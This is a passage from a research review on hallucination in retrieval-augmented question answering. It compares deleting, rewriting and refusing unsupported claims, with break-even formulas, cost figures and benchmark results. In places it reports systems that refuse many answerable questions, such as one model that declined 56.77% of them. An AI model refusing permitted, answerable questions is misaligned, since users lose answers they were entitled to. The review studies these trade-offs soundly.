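A later study, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), used a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, which decided when to search again. It reports empty answers separately from supported ones. The next table converts these results to approximate numbers per 1,000 questions.

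| Dataset | Target | Still answered | Fully supported | Partly or wholly unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No deletion | 1,000 | 814 | 186 |
| | 80% | 977 | 808 | 169 |
| | 95% | 365 | 347 | 17 |
| Natural Questions | No deletion | 1,000 | 653 | 347 |
| | 80% | 793 | 619 | 174 |
| | 95% | 172 | 154 | 19 |
| TriviaQA | No deletion | 1,000 | 853 | 147 |
| | 80% | 985 | 844 | 141 |
| | 95% | 512 | 489 | 23 |

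The 80% target halved the unsupported answers on Natural Questions and lost only 34 supported ones. The 95% target removed most of the remaining unsupported answers, but also three-quarters of the supported ones. If a good answer again earns 1 point and a bad one loses L points, the 95% target beats no deletion only when L is above about 1.5 on Natural Questions and nearly 3 on the other two datasets. These figures come from just 60 questions per dataset, and GPT-6 Luna judged whether its own claims were supported.

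The scoring method probably explains much of the loss. To score a claim, Rehman and Yeh multiply its similarity to a retrieved passage by that passage's similarity to the search query. A claim with one wrong number can be almost as similar to the passage as the correct claim. If false claims score nearly as high as true ones, the system has to delete many true claims to meet the target.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that small support models scored claims as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computing. But even with a good scorer, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the guaranteed target when they calibrated on claims from one model and tested on claims from another. It also fell when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to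 the calibration data brought the share back up to the target but left many more answers empty.

### The Leiden repair study

Mulakkayala and colleagues at Leiden University published the most direct comparison of repairs in August 2026. They ran a detector on RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers, and it flagged 916. Human annotators had marked unsupported content in 740 of these and none in the other 176.

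A program split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model estimated how likely it was that the source supported each one. The 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 went through three kinds of repair:

- **Deletion** removed every one of these claims.
- **Substitution** replaced a claim with the most similar piece of source text, or deleted the claim if that text failed a check.
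- **Rewriting** had a smaller Qwen model reword the claim. If the result failed the check, the system tried substitution and then deletion.

The check looked for numbers, dates and names in the new text that were missing from the source, then scored the text for support. The name "rewriting" is slightly misleading, because the check rejected so many rewrites that only 913 claims were rewritten, while 459 were replaced with source text and 1,642 were deleted.

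Three language models judged the original and repaired answers. The next table shows the share of the 916 answers in which each judge found something unsupported.

| | Original | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |

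Deletion reduced judged errors the most but kept only 64.3% of the text, compared with 80.1% for rewriting. All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, although the difference between substitution and rewriting was not statistically significant for Llama.

The judges disagreed about almost everything else, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages. Deletion cut the error rate by 39 percentage points according to Qwen and by 4 according to Gemma. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.07 to 0.48 across pairs of judges. Of the 176 answers that human annotators had marked clean, Qwen called 25.6% clean, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%.

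The system edited 83.5% of those 176 clean answers, and deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each answer it edited. The claim-scoring step caused these edits. Among the claims that the researchers could match to human labels, it caught 85.8% of the unsupported ones, but its precision was only 0.401, so about three in five of the claims it sent for repair were ones the annotators had not marked.

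The annotators may have missed some errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a second round of labelling that found unsupported text in 676 RAGTruth answers originally marked clean. But the corpus has about 10,000 such answers, so missed errors probably explain only a small part of the 83.5%.

Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired answers were complete, readable or useful. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence from the source that described its menu as "too scattered and overwhelming". They counted this as retained content, although the new sentence contained no information about the ambience.

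### Correct claims that repair makes wrong

A false alarm does more damage when the system rewrites the claim than when it only warns the reader. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* traced this damage claim by claim. GPT-5.4 answered 160 heart-disease questions from memory, a cheaper model checked the claims against European guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims it rejected. Three runs with each of four search methods produced 1,920 final answers.

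The researchers reviewed all 606 claims that the checker rejected in its first pass. Only 284 (47%) were real errors, which a doctor confirmed. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, and the rest matched a different source or another version of the guidelines.

Many of these were the same claim from different runs. After repeats were grouped, 38 of 59 real errors were corrected. But of 75 claims that the checker had wrongly rejected, 15 became false after rewriting. The rewriter had been told to correct claims that were already right, and changing a correct dose or threshold usually makes it wrong.

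The paper reports that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, and that rewriting had introduced 35% of the remaining errors. The 1.7% is almost certainly too low, because it counts only claims that the checker still rejected at the end. When the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts, the results implied that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 claims (95% confidence interval roughly 100 to 960). If each were in a different answer, nearly a quarter of the answers would contain one.

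### Why deleting more always improves the score

Let K be the set of claims left in an answer, and let u(c) be 1 if claim c is unsupported and 0 if it is supported. The number of unsupported claims is

U(K) = Σ u(c), summed over the claims in K.

Deleting a claim lowers U by 1 if the claim was unsupported and leaves it unchanged otherwise. No deletion can raise it, so an empty answer always gets a perfect score. The same is true of a score that asks only whether an answer contains anything unsupported. (Neither score registers the misleading text that deleting a qualifier can leave behind.)

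In the Leiden study, deletion removed 37% of the claims that the researchers could match to human labels. It removed 86% of the unsupported claims, but also 27% of the supported ones, a loss that U does not count. Deleting the same number of claims at random would have removed, on average, 37% of the unsupported claims, and this would still have improved a score based on U.

Counting the text that survives helps, but the count includes the irrelevant sentence about the menu. A better test is whether the remaining text has enough correct information to answer the question, which Chen and colleagues measure as "sufficient correctness". Gao and colleagues ran a similar test by having a model extract a short answer from each text before and after editing. RARR's edits raised accuracy by roughly 5% on factual questions but slightly lowered it on yes-or-no questions that require reasoning.

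### Refusing every flagged answer

Mulakkayala and colleagues' counts show what would happen if the system refused all 916 flagged answers and delivered the other 1,784, though the researchers did not test refusal.

| | Deliver everything | Refuse flagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean answers delivered | 1,757 | 1,581 |
| Unsupported answers delivered | 943 | 203 |
| Clean answers refused | 0 | 176 |
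| Unsupported answers refused | 0 | 740 |
| Coverage | 100% | 66.1% |
| Unsupported share of delivered answers | 34.9% | 11.4% |

Refusing flagged answers cuts the unsupported share by about two-thirds but also withholds a tenth of the clean answers. Refusing would be worthwhile whenever L is above 176/740, or about 0.24, so even someone who considers an unsupported answer only mildly harmful should prefer refusing flagged answers to delivering everything.

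These figures make refusal look better than it is, for several reasons. The detector had trained on other answers from the same corpus, written by the same six models. It also came from the best of five training runs, although three of the others scored within about two points of it and the fifth failed. Most of the flagged answers were business overviews, and only 134 responded to questions. "Clean" here means only faithful, so some of the 1,581 answers may be wrong or fail to address the question.

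The high error rate of these old models matters even more. At the 3% error rate considered earlier, about four in five flags would be false alarms, so refusing would be worthwhile only if L exceeded about 4.

The study's figures also allow a rough comparison between refusal and repair. After deletion, the Qwen judge rated 418 of the 916 flagged answers clean and found something unsupported in the other 498. Delivering all of them would therefore be better than refusing them all only if L were below 0.84. With Llama as the judge, the limit is 0.53, and with Gemma it is 0.05. The judges rejected most of the answers that people considered clean, so the true limit is probably higher. A system could also run the detector again after the repair and refuse only the answers that still fail, but Mulakkayala and colleagues did not test this.

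## Prevention compared with detection and refusal

Refusing flagged answers lowers the error rate but doesn't correct any answers. Rewriting the question or passages can correct wrong answers, but it can also spoil answers that would have been right. To find out which approach serves users better, researchers would need to run the same questions through both and count right answers, wrong answers and refusals. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Acurai's 37-case test and the QueryBandits experiments had no detector, and most studies of detectors leave the question and passages unchanged. The closest evidence comes from systems that combine elements of both approaches.

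### The closest experiments

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built around Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model. The model first answers from memory, and the system returns that answer if its confidence score is high enough. Otherwise the system searches trusted sites and then the wider web, drops irrelevant documents, writes a new answer and checks its claims. If it still can't support an answer, it returns an apology instead. A judge model rated the pipeline's answer better than the plain model's on 365 of 586 questions and worse on 65.

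The plain model had no search, so search alone could explain most of this. Haque and colleagues did not test the document filter or the claim check separately. Their system's refusals are also hard to assess. On FreshQA, a set of questions about current events, they count 116 of 150 replies as correct denials, although only about 59 of the questions (39%) had a false or unresolved premise. "No" may have been the right answer to some of the other questions, but some of these replies may have been false refusals.

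*Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026) compared preventive rules with later checks more directly, although its task was rewriting CVs to suit job adverts, with no retrieval. Rules in the prompt prohibited, for example, inventing companies or changing qualifications. Four further layers added limits on which technologies could appear in which years, automatic checks, and a second model as reviewer. On 25 invented CVs, GPT-4.1-nano made 62 detected errors with no safeguards, none with the prompt rules alone, and three with all five layers.

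This doesn't show that the extra layers did harm, because three errors are very few and Indukuri and Agrawal think two of them were false alarms. They argue that the layers matter more for weaker models and more random output. But they tested the prompt rules alone only once, with one model at its least random setting. One of their error detectors also shares its code with one of the safeguards, so it can't find anything the safeguard missed.

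In *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, Chong (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment on 24 questions about five long public documents, such as the EU's data protection regulation. Chong tested all 16 on/off combinations of four features, with two answering models. One feature splits the question into up to four searches before the model answers. Another is a completeness check, which lists the parts of the question and looks for any missing from the answer. If one is missing, the system searches again and writes a new answer.

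A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The completeness check raised the average score by 0.39 and the accuracy score by 0.25. Splitting the question raised the average by 0.12, which was not statistically significant, and barely changed accuracy. Loading whole pages whose headings match the question raised the average by 0.18. Adding neighbouring text made no difference.

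Chong concludes that verifying answers matters more than optimising retrieval. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because the completeness check includes a second search and a second attempt at the answer. A fairer test would also include a version that always searches and answers twice, without the check. The check looks for missing content, not unsupported statements, and Chong did not count refusals. The check's benefit ranged from 0.09 on simple questions to 0.65 on questions that asked for exhaustive lists, so the average depends heavily on the mix of questions.

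The scoring did count refusals for two entries to the KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition. Meta's challenges there in 2024 and 2025 gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the score with L = 1. *Revisiting the Solution of Meta KDD Cup 2024* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports results on 1,371 questions after removing different parts of the entry. *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (Chen, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) does the same for roughly 104 questions about photographs, judging by the percentages.

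| Entry and version | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, full system | 46.8% | 15.5% | 37.7% |
| 2024, without reranking | 43.5% | 14.4% | 42.1% |
| 2024, without cautionary examples and reasoning | 52.1% | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| 2025, standard RAG | 27.9% | 62.5% | 9.6% |
| 2025, full system | 14.4% | 2.9% | 82.7% |
| 2025, without either check | 3.8% | 1.0% | 95.2% |

In the 2024 entry, reranking the passages led to more right answers and slightly more wrong ones, because the system refused less often. Showing the model examples of questions with false premises and asking it to reason step by step cut wrong answers by 11 percentage points and right answers by 5. (The paper describes this as a reduction in hallucinations of up to 71%, but a fall from 26.6% to 15.5% is 41%.) Reranking is worthwhile if L is below about 2.7, and the cautionary prompts are worthwhile if L is above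 about 0.5. Neither method detects unsupported answers, so this is a comparison between better search and a more cautious model.

The 2025 entry does have checks on the finished answer. Compared with standard RAG, the full system cut wrong answers from 65 to 3 but also cut right answers from 29 to 15, which is worthwhile if L is above about 0.23. It is unclear how much the checks contributed. Without either of them the system refused even more often, yet adding a check that can only withhold answers should never increase the number delivered. The versions must have differed in some other way that the paper doesn't explain.

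### Which errors each approach can reach

| Error | Rewriting beforehand | Checking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads a passage | Clearer wording may prevent it | Can catch it if the detector has the original passage |
| The search misses a passage that exists | A better query may find it | Can flag an invented answer, but only a new search can find the right one |
| The collection lacks the fact | Can't supply it, and may bring in more misleading passages | Can flag an invented answer, so that the system refuses |
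| The question has a false premise | Can flag the premise or hide it | Can catch it if the passages contradict the premise |
| A source is wrong | May make the false statement more persuasive | Passes an answer that repeats it |
| The model adds something from memory | Fuller passages may leave fewer gaps to fill | Can flag it, even when it is true |

Rewriting is more useful when the search misses a passage the user needs, while detection is more useful when the collection lacks the fact, since refusing to answer is then the best outcome. Neither method works when a source is false, unless the system compares it with other sources.

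Both approaches can also miss false premises. When asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, Haque and colleagues' pipeline found reports of his 2022 win and wrongly confirmed it as his second. The sources support the win, so a check that overlooks the word "second" will pass the answer. Such errors contributed to about 14 of the 65 cases in which the judge preferred the plain model. Haque and colleagues suggest checking the premise before searching. In about nine cases, the model strayed from the question to a side topic in a retrieved document, and a support check would probably miss that too.

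### The break-even point

Let u be the share of answers that are unsupported without any safeguard, and r the share of these that a detector catches. If the system refuses every flagged answer, the unsupported answers that still reach users, as a share of all questions, are

u(1 − r).

Suppose that rewriting instead fixes a share p of the unsupported answers but spoils a share d of the sound ones, where "sound" means supported. The unsupported share is then

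u(1 − p) + d(1 − u).

Rewriting leaves fewer unsupported answers than refusal when

u(1 − p) + d(1 − u) < u(1 − r),

which rearranges to

p > r + d(1 − u)/u.

Rewriting has to fix as many unsupported answers as the detector catches, plus enough to make up for the supported answers that rewriting spoils. In the counts from Mulakkayala and colleagues, the unsupported share of answers is u = 0.349, and the detector catches a share r = 0.785 of those. If rewriting spoils a share d = 0.02 of the supported answers, the share p of unsupported answers it fixes must exceed 0.785 + 0.02 × 0.651/0.349, or about 0.82.

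That is a demanding standard. In the mathematics test by Qi and colleagues, rewriting fixed about 42% of wrong answers and spoiled about 6% of right ones. Wood and Forbes reported 37 successes, which would put the share of wrong answers fixed close to 100% for contradictions, but they did not measure how many right answers were spoiled.

However, the break-even point does not account for the sound answers that users lose. The same detector flagged a share f = 0.10 of sound answers, so refusal gives sound answers to a share (1 − u)(1 − f) of questions, while rewriting gives them to a share (1 − u)(1 − d) + up. Whenever d is smaller than f, rewriting delivers more sound answers even if it fixes no unsupported ones. The next table shows the results per 1,000 questions, assuming the rewriting system answers every question.

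| System | Sound | Unsupported | Refused | Rewriting scores higher if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and refusal | 586 | 75 | 339 | |
| Rewriting, p = 0.2 | 708 | 292 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Rewriting, p = 0.4 | 777 | 223 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Rewriting, p = 0.6 | 847 | 153 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Rewriting, p = 0.8 | 917 | 83 | 0 | 43 |

The last column divides the extra sound answers by the extra unsupported ones. At p = 0.4, close to the rate in the mathematics test, rewriting gives users 192 more sound answers and 147 more unsupported ones. So the choice depends on how much harm an error would do.

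Rewriting looks much worse when errors are rare, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to damage. If only 3% of answers are unsupported and d is still 0.02, p would have to reach 1.43 to match refusal, which is impossible. Rewriting would have to fix 65% of the errors just to avoid adding more than it removes. Refusal also does worse at this error rate, because most of the detector's flags would be false alarms.

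### Combining the two approaches

A system can rewrite first and run a detector afterwards. With the RAGTruth figures and p = 0.4, rewriting leaves 777 sound answers and 223 unsupported ones. If the detector is as accurate as before, refusing flagged answers leaves about 700 sound answers and 48 unsupported ones, compared with 586 and 75 from refusal alone.

The errors that remain after rewriting may be harder to detect. If the detector catches more than about 66% of them, combining rewriting with refusal still leaves fewer unsupported answers than refusal alone.

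Another option is to check the rewritten passages before the model answers. Li, Hua and colleagues found that this could lower accuracy when the checker was allowed to edit the text. In a further test, the checker only labelled each sentence as supported or unsupported, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. Much of the loss therefore came from the editing rather than from mistaken judgments about support. The hallucination rate was 19.7% with no checker, 18.2% with labels and 17.2% with edits.

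A flag can also start a new search. *Retrieve Only When It Needs* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind called Rowen. A model first answers from memory. It then answers six rewordings of the question in both English and Chinese, and a second model answers them too. If too few answers agree, Rowen searches the web and the first model corrects its original answer using the results. Otherwise, Rowen returns the original answer.

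Rowen raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 61.4% to 75.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. It ran searches for only 20% of the questions. If the searches alone produced the gain, they must have changed about seven in ten of the answers to those questions from wrong to right. That is possible with yes-or-no questions, but Rowen also starts by prompting the model to reason carefully, which may have helped.

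Rowen never refuses to answer. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a procedure that can refuse, although it does not run a new search. If a detector flags the first answer, the model writes another, and the system refuses only if the detector flags both. This procedure leaves unflagged answers unchanged, whereas changing how the model writes every answer can make good ones worse.

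Retrying only flagged answers is most useful when errors are rare. In the 3% example, with p = 0.4 and d = 0.02, rewriting every question would raise the number of unsupported answers from 30 to 37 per 1,000. Retrying only the flagged answers, with the same p and d, would lower it to about 23 before any refusals. But p and d may differ for flagged answers, especially if the system tells the model to correct a mistake that isn't there. In the heart-disease study, rewriting made a fifth of the wrongly rejected claims false. At that rate, retrying flagged answers would instead raise the total to about 40.

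In the DeclineCraft tests by Thakur and colleagues, further searches led to fewer correct refusals, so a system that searches again before refusing should check the second answer at least as strictly as the first.

Using prevention and checking together probably improves answers by less than the sum of their separate gains. In Chong's experiment, the version with all four features scored 4.35, barely above the 4.31 for the completeness check alone. Loading whole pages raised the score by 0.30 without the check but only about 0.06 with it. Chong's published averages imply a similar pattern for splitting the question, which added about 0.19 without the check and 0.05 with it. The features may fill the same gaps, though the statistical evidence for either pattern is weak.

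A detector can also help train the parts of a system that run before it. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) trains a query planner, an evidence selector and an answering model by reinforcement learning, and a hallucination critic contributes to the reward. Removing the critic lowered the average F1 of an 8-billion-parameter model by 2.6 points. Leaving the planner or selector out of this training also lowered performance, but by less than leaving out the answering model. These scores don't show whether the system refused more often.

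### Model calls, delay and money

The next table shows the measured time per question. The times come from different hardware and models, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Step or system | Model calls | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the question, in Chong's test | 1 extra | From 86 to 99 seconds |
| Completeness check, in Chong's test | 1 or 2 extra per round, plus any new answers | From 92 to 210 seconds |
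| Keyword filter before ranking, in the 2024 KDD Cup entry | None extra | From 68 to 6 seconds |
| Rowen | 6 to 8 in total, with 0.5 to 1.5 searches | Not reported |
| The full 2025 KDD Cup entry | Up to 6 in total | Under a 10-second limit |

The figures for splitting the question are averages over the versions without the completeness check. Chong ran each version only once per question and model, so a difference of 13 seconds could easily be noise. The completeness check adds two minutes, which is much too large a difference to be noise.

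Prevention can save time. The keyword filter in the entry by Ouyang and colleagues discards most of the text from 50 web pages before the slower ranking begins, and the share of right answers rose from 44.3% to 48.2%. EffComp halved the time per question by deleting sentences. Checking can also be fast: LettuceDetect can process at least 30 answers a second. The completeness check is slow because the system searches again and writes new answers.

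None of these studies reports a price per answer. Haque and colleagues cite research in which MiniCheck, a small support model, matched GPT-4 at checking facts for one four-hundredth of the cost. With a checker that cheap, most of the expense comes from what the system does after a flag. If rewriting a question costs w, a check costs c, and a second attempt at a flagged answer costs a, checking is cheaper when

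c + sa < w,

where s is the share of answers flagged. If c is negligible and a second attempt costs five times as much as rewriting, the two approaches cost the same when the detector flags a fifth of the answers. Mulakkayala and colleagues' detector flagged about a third. In the 3% example it would flag only 12%, although four-fifths of those second attempts would be for answers that were already sound.

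Rewriting makes every user wait slightly longer, while second attempts make a few users wait much longer. Checking the finished answer also prevents the system from showing text as the model writes it, unless users accept that the system may later withdraw some sentences. Chen, Wongso and colleagues cite research in which people felt more tense and frustrated when a response took longer than 7 to 10 seconds, so a slow second attempt may be impractical even when it would produce a better answer.

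## How often systems in use answer accurately, err or refuse, and how users react

Companies that sell question-answering products seldom disclose how their products search for information, rewrite text or check answers, so outsiders can usually judge them only by the answers they give. A few evaluations count accurate answers, errors and refusals separately. Others publish only an error rate, which can be the same for a product that answers most questions accurately and one that refuses most of them.

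### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models answer factual questions correctly and decline when they can't. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The models answer without searching, so the results don't directly describe RAG systems. A model that guesses when it can't recall a fact may also guess when a search fails, but retrieved passages can change its behaviour a lot. In the DeclineCraft tests, correct refusals rose from 17% to 56% after one search.

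The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including law, health and software. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed 600 questions it had already published and others that had become too easy, corrected some, and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. GPT-5.6 Luna grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

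Let A be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and W the share it answers incorrectly. The net score is

100(A − W),

which is the score with L = 1, expressed per 100 questions. The "hallucination rate" is

H = W/(1 − A),

meaning wrong answers divided by all replies that are not fully correct.

H is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one, but it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose one model gets 50% of questions right, gets 25% wrong and refuses 25%. Its H is 50%. A second model gets 80% right, gets 15% wrong and refuses 5%, so its H is 75%, although it gives fewer wrong answers. A user's chance of reading something false is W, which equals H(1 − A).

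The next table converts the published figures to percentages of all questions. The version 1.1 rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page as of 1 November 2026. The older rows come from a note that Artificial Analysis (2026) published when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. The error rate among answers excludes partial answers and refusals.

| Version | Model | Right | Wrong | Refused or partial | Error rate among answers |
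|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24 |
| 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 7 |
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 26 |
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 25 |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the board, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54, against 46 for Fable 5.1). Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than Gemini 4 Carbon, so it is the better choice only if L is below about 0.5. The extra wrong answers might be acceptable to someone brainstorming quiz questions, but not for checking a drug interaction.

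The "refused or partial" column includes both refusals and partial answers. On the older version, Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, so it refused 6.6%, and the other 2.4% in the column must have been partial answers. The published figures don't allow the same split for Gemini 4 Carbon.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest H, at 4%. But it isn't among the top three for net score, so it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly. The test can't show how many of its refusals were false, because nobody knows what it would have answered if forced to guess.

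The older rows show the effect of making a model more willing to answer. Compared with Fable 5, Fable 5.1 got 1.8 percentage points more right and 1.8 points more wrong, so its net score stayed level. About half of the extra answers were right, so they are worth having only if L is below 1.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar shift in Claude Opus 5, which was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8 but answered more often when uncertain. Its H was 14 points higher, at 50%. Opus 5 therefore gave more wrong answers in total, unless Opus 4.8 was already at least 75% accurate, which would have been above the record at the time.

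Still, the best models have improved greatly. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0 when the test came out in November 2025. A year later the top net score was 54, even though most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original.

Artificial Analysis also uses accuracy and H in its Intelligence Index, a broader ranking of models. Accuracy has a weight of 10% and 1 − H a weight of 5%. With the rounded figures for Fable 5.1, the two parts contribute

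10 × 0.68 + 5 × (1 − 0.22/0.32) = 8.36 points.

Suppose Fable 5.1 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously refused, and made no new errors. The contribution would become

10 × 0.69 + 5 × (1 − 0.22/0.31) = 8.35 points.

So the index would slightly penalise the model for turning refusals into right answers, because doing so shrinks the denominator of H. The net score would rise by 1 point, as it should.

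The results for the Fable models also describe a service rather than a single model, because Anthropic's system can pass requests that it flags for safety to another model. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this in about 8% of the tasks it gave Fable 5 across the index. Many of these were scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. The scores therefore reflect what a user would get, but they are a less precise measure of how well one model declines questions it would get wrong.

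A model can have a low error rate among the answers it gives and still refuse many answerable questions. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, cite an example from HalluLens, a benchmark by Bang and colleagues. On one of its factual tests, a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters had the lowest error rate among attempted answers, but it refused 56.77% of the answerable questions, so it can't have answered more than about 43% of them correctly.

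### Legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested commercial legal research tools that search a database and write an answer from what they find. They put about 200 questions to each tool. They counted a response as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no supporting source.

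Two of the tools each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, but they were not equally reliable. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI, from Thomson Reuters, gave incomplete responses to more than 60%, so it must have answered fewer than a quarter accurately. Excluding incomplete responses, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with more than 42% of Ask Practical Law AI's.

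A third tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, was accurate on 42% of the questions and hallucinated on 33%. It is a better choice than Ask Practical Law AI only when wrong answers do little harm, much as in the invented thousand-question example. All of these tools made fewer errors than GPT-4 did without a legal database, so retrieval probably helped, though it fell well short of eliminating hallucinations.

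The incomplete responses aren't evidence for or against a particular safeguard, because the vendors didn't disclose enough to show whether a refusal came from poor search, a strict instruction or a detector. Ask Practical Law AI searched a narrower collection of practical guides, which may not have contained many of the answers, and in that case refusing was correct. The tools have also changed since 2024, so the percentages shouldn't guide a purchase today.

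Newer legal tests use longer tasks. In Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, models work as agents to produce legal documents. The test has 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas. Three judge models grade each document against a list of requirements, but a task scores zero if the document contains any material hallucination, even if it meets every requirement.

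That rule is sensible for legal work, where one invented case can ruin a filing. But a judge also fails a document that misses a single requirement, so a fabricated precedent and an omission count the same in the headline score. The score measures how often a lawyer gets a fully usable document, but doesn't show whether a model's failures come from inventing material or leaving it out.

### News and health questions

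NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests ten leading chatbots on false claims circulating in the news. The next table shows the share of responses in each category for August 2024 and August 2025, as compared in its 2025 report.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |

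Most of the coverage was about the near-doubling of false claims, but corrections increased too. Chatbots stopped declining to answer, and corrections rose by 14 percentage points while repetitions of false claims rose by 17. The newer behaviour scores higher only if L, the harm of repeating a false claim relative to the benefit of correcting one, is below about 0.8. L is probably higher than that for false news stories, since readers can pass them on.

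NewsGuard attributed the change partly to live web search, which lets a chatbot answer questions about recent events but also exposes it to unreliable sites. This is plausible, but the companies also changed their models and instructions during the year, and no one has published a test that separates these causes. The false claims also differed between years. A support check would not have helped much with unreliable sites, since an answer copied from a propaganda site is supported by its source.

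The figures also overstate how often ordinary users see false news, because every question concerned a known falsehood and a third of the prompts were written to imitate someone trying to produce misinformation. Rates varied widely by product, with Claude repeating false claims in 10% of its responses in August 2025 and Inflection's chatbot in 57%.

Chatbots rarely refused health questions either. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* summarises a study, published in April 2026, in which researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Only two of the 250 responses were refusals, both from Meta AI. One concerned anabolic steroids and the other alternative cancer treatments.

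The researchers judged 30% of the responses somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, meaning they could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Open-ended questions accounted for 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic responses. This fits the general pattern that longer answers have more room for error, although open-ended questions, unlike yes-or-no questions, can also invite misleading lists.

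Half of the answers were therefore unsatisfactory, while fewer than 1% were refusals. For some of the unsatisfactory answers, which were incomplete or gave unscientific claims equal weight with scientific ones, a better answer would have helped more than a refusal. The researchers designed their questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, and acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the problem. They note that chatbots don't look up current data by default, so the study is weak evidence about retrieval.

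Later studies used newer models but are small. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026) examined 44 answers about a wrist injury, 11 from each of four chatbots. Eight answers contained something inaccurate or misleading, four from Microsoft's Copilot and four from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave no such answers, but zero errors in 11 answers is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 28%. The reviewers found no potentially harmful advice.

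A product can also decline part of a request. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026), Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. ChatGPT and DeepSeek always gave references, but between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT's and between 10% and 58% of DeepSeek's were fabricated, depending on the group of questions. A count of completely refused questions would miss Claude's omissions, although the user might have wanted the references. Withholding a reference is much better than inventing one, because a reader may treat an invented reference as evidence that the answer is right.

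### How people rate refusals

Nahar and colleagues tested whether people would prefer a refusal to a wrong answer. On 17 February 2026, they recruited 600 American adults through the research platform Prolific. They excluded one who failed an attention check, leaving 599. Each participant saw 18 questions with prepared answers, displayed as if a chatbot were typing them.

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong. For each one, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an accurate answer and a believable false one, each two sentences long. One question was whether American lawyers can lie for their clients. The accurate answer was that they can't, and the false one was that they can sometimes bend the truth. The refusals were statements that the system couldn't answer. Some included a reason, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that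 it had found conflicting information.

The researchers divided people into five groups of about 120. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two each, and two groups saw four each. One group in each pair was given reasons for the refusals, and the other was not. In every group, half of the remaining answers were accurate and half were false. People rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5, and the next table shows the averages.

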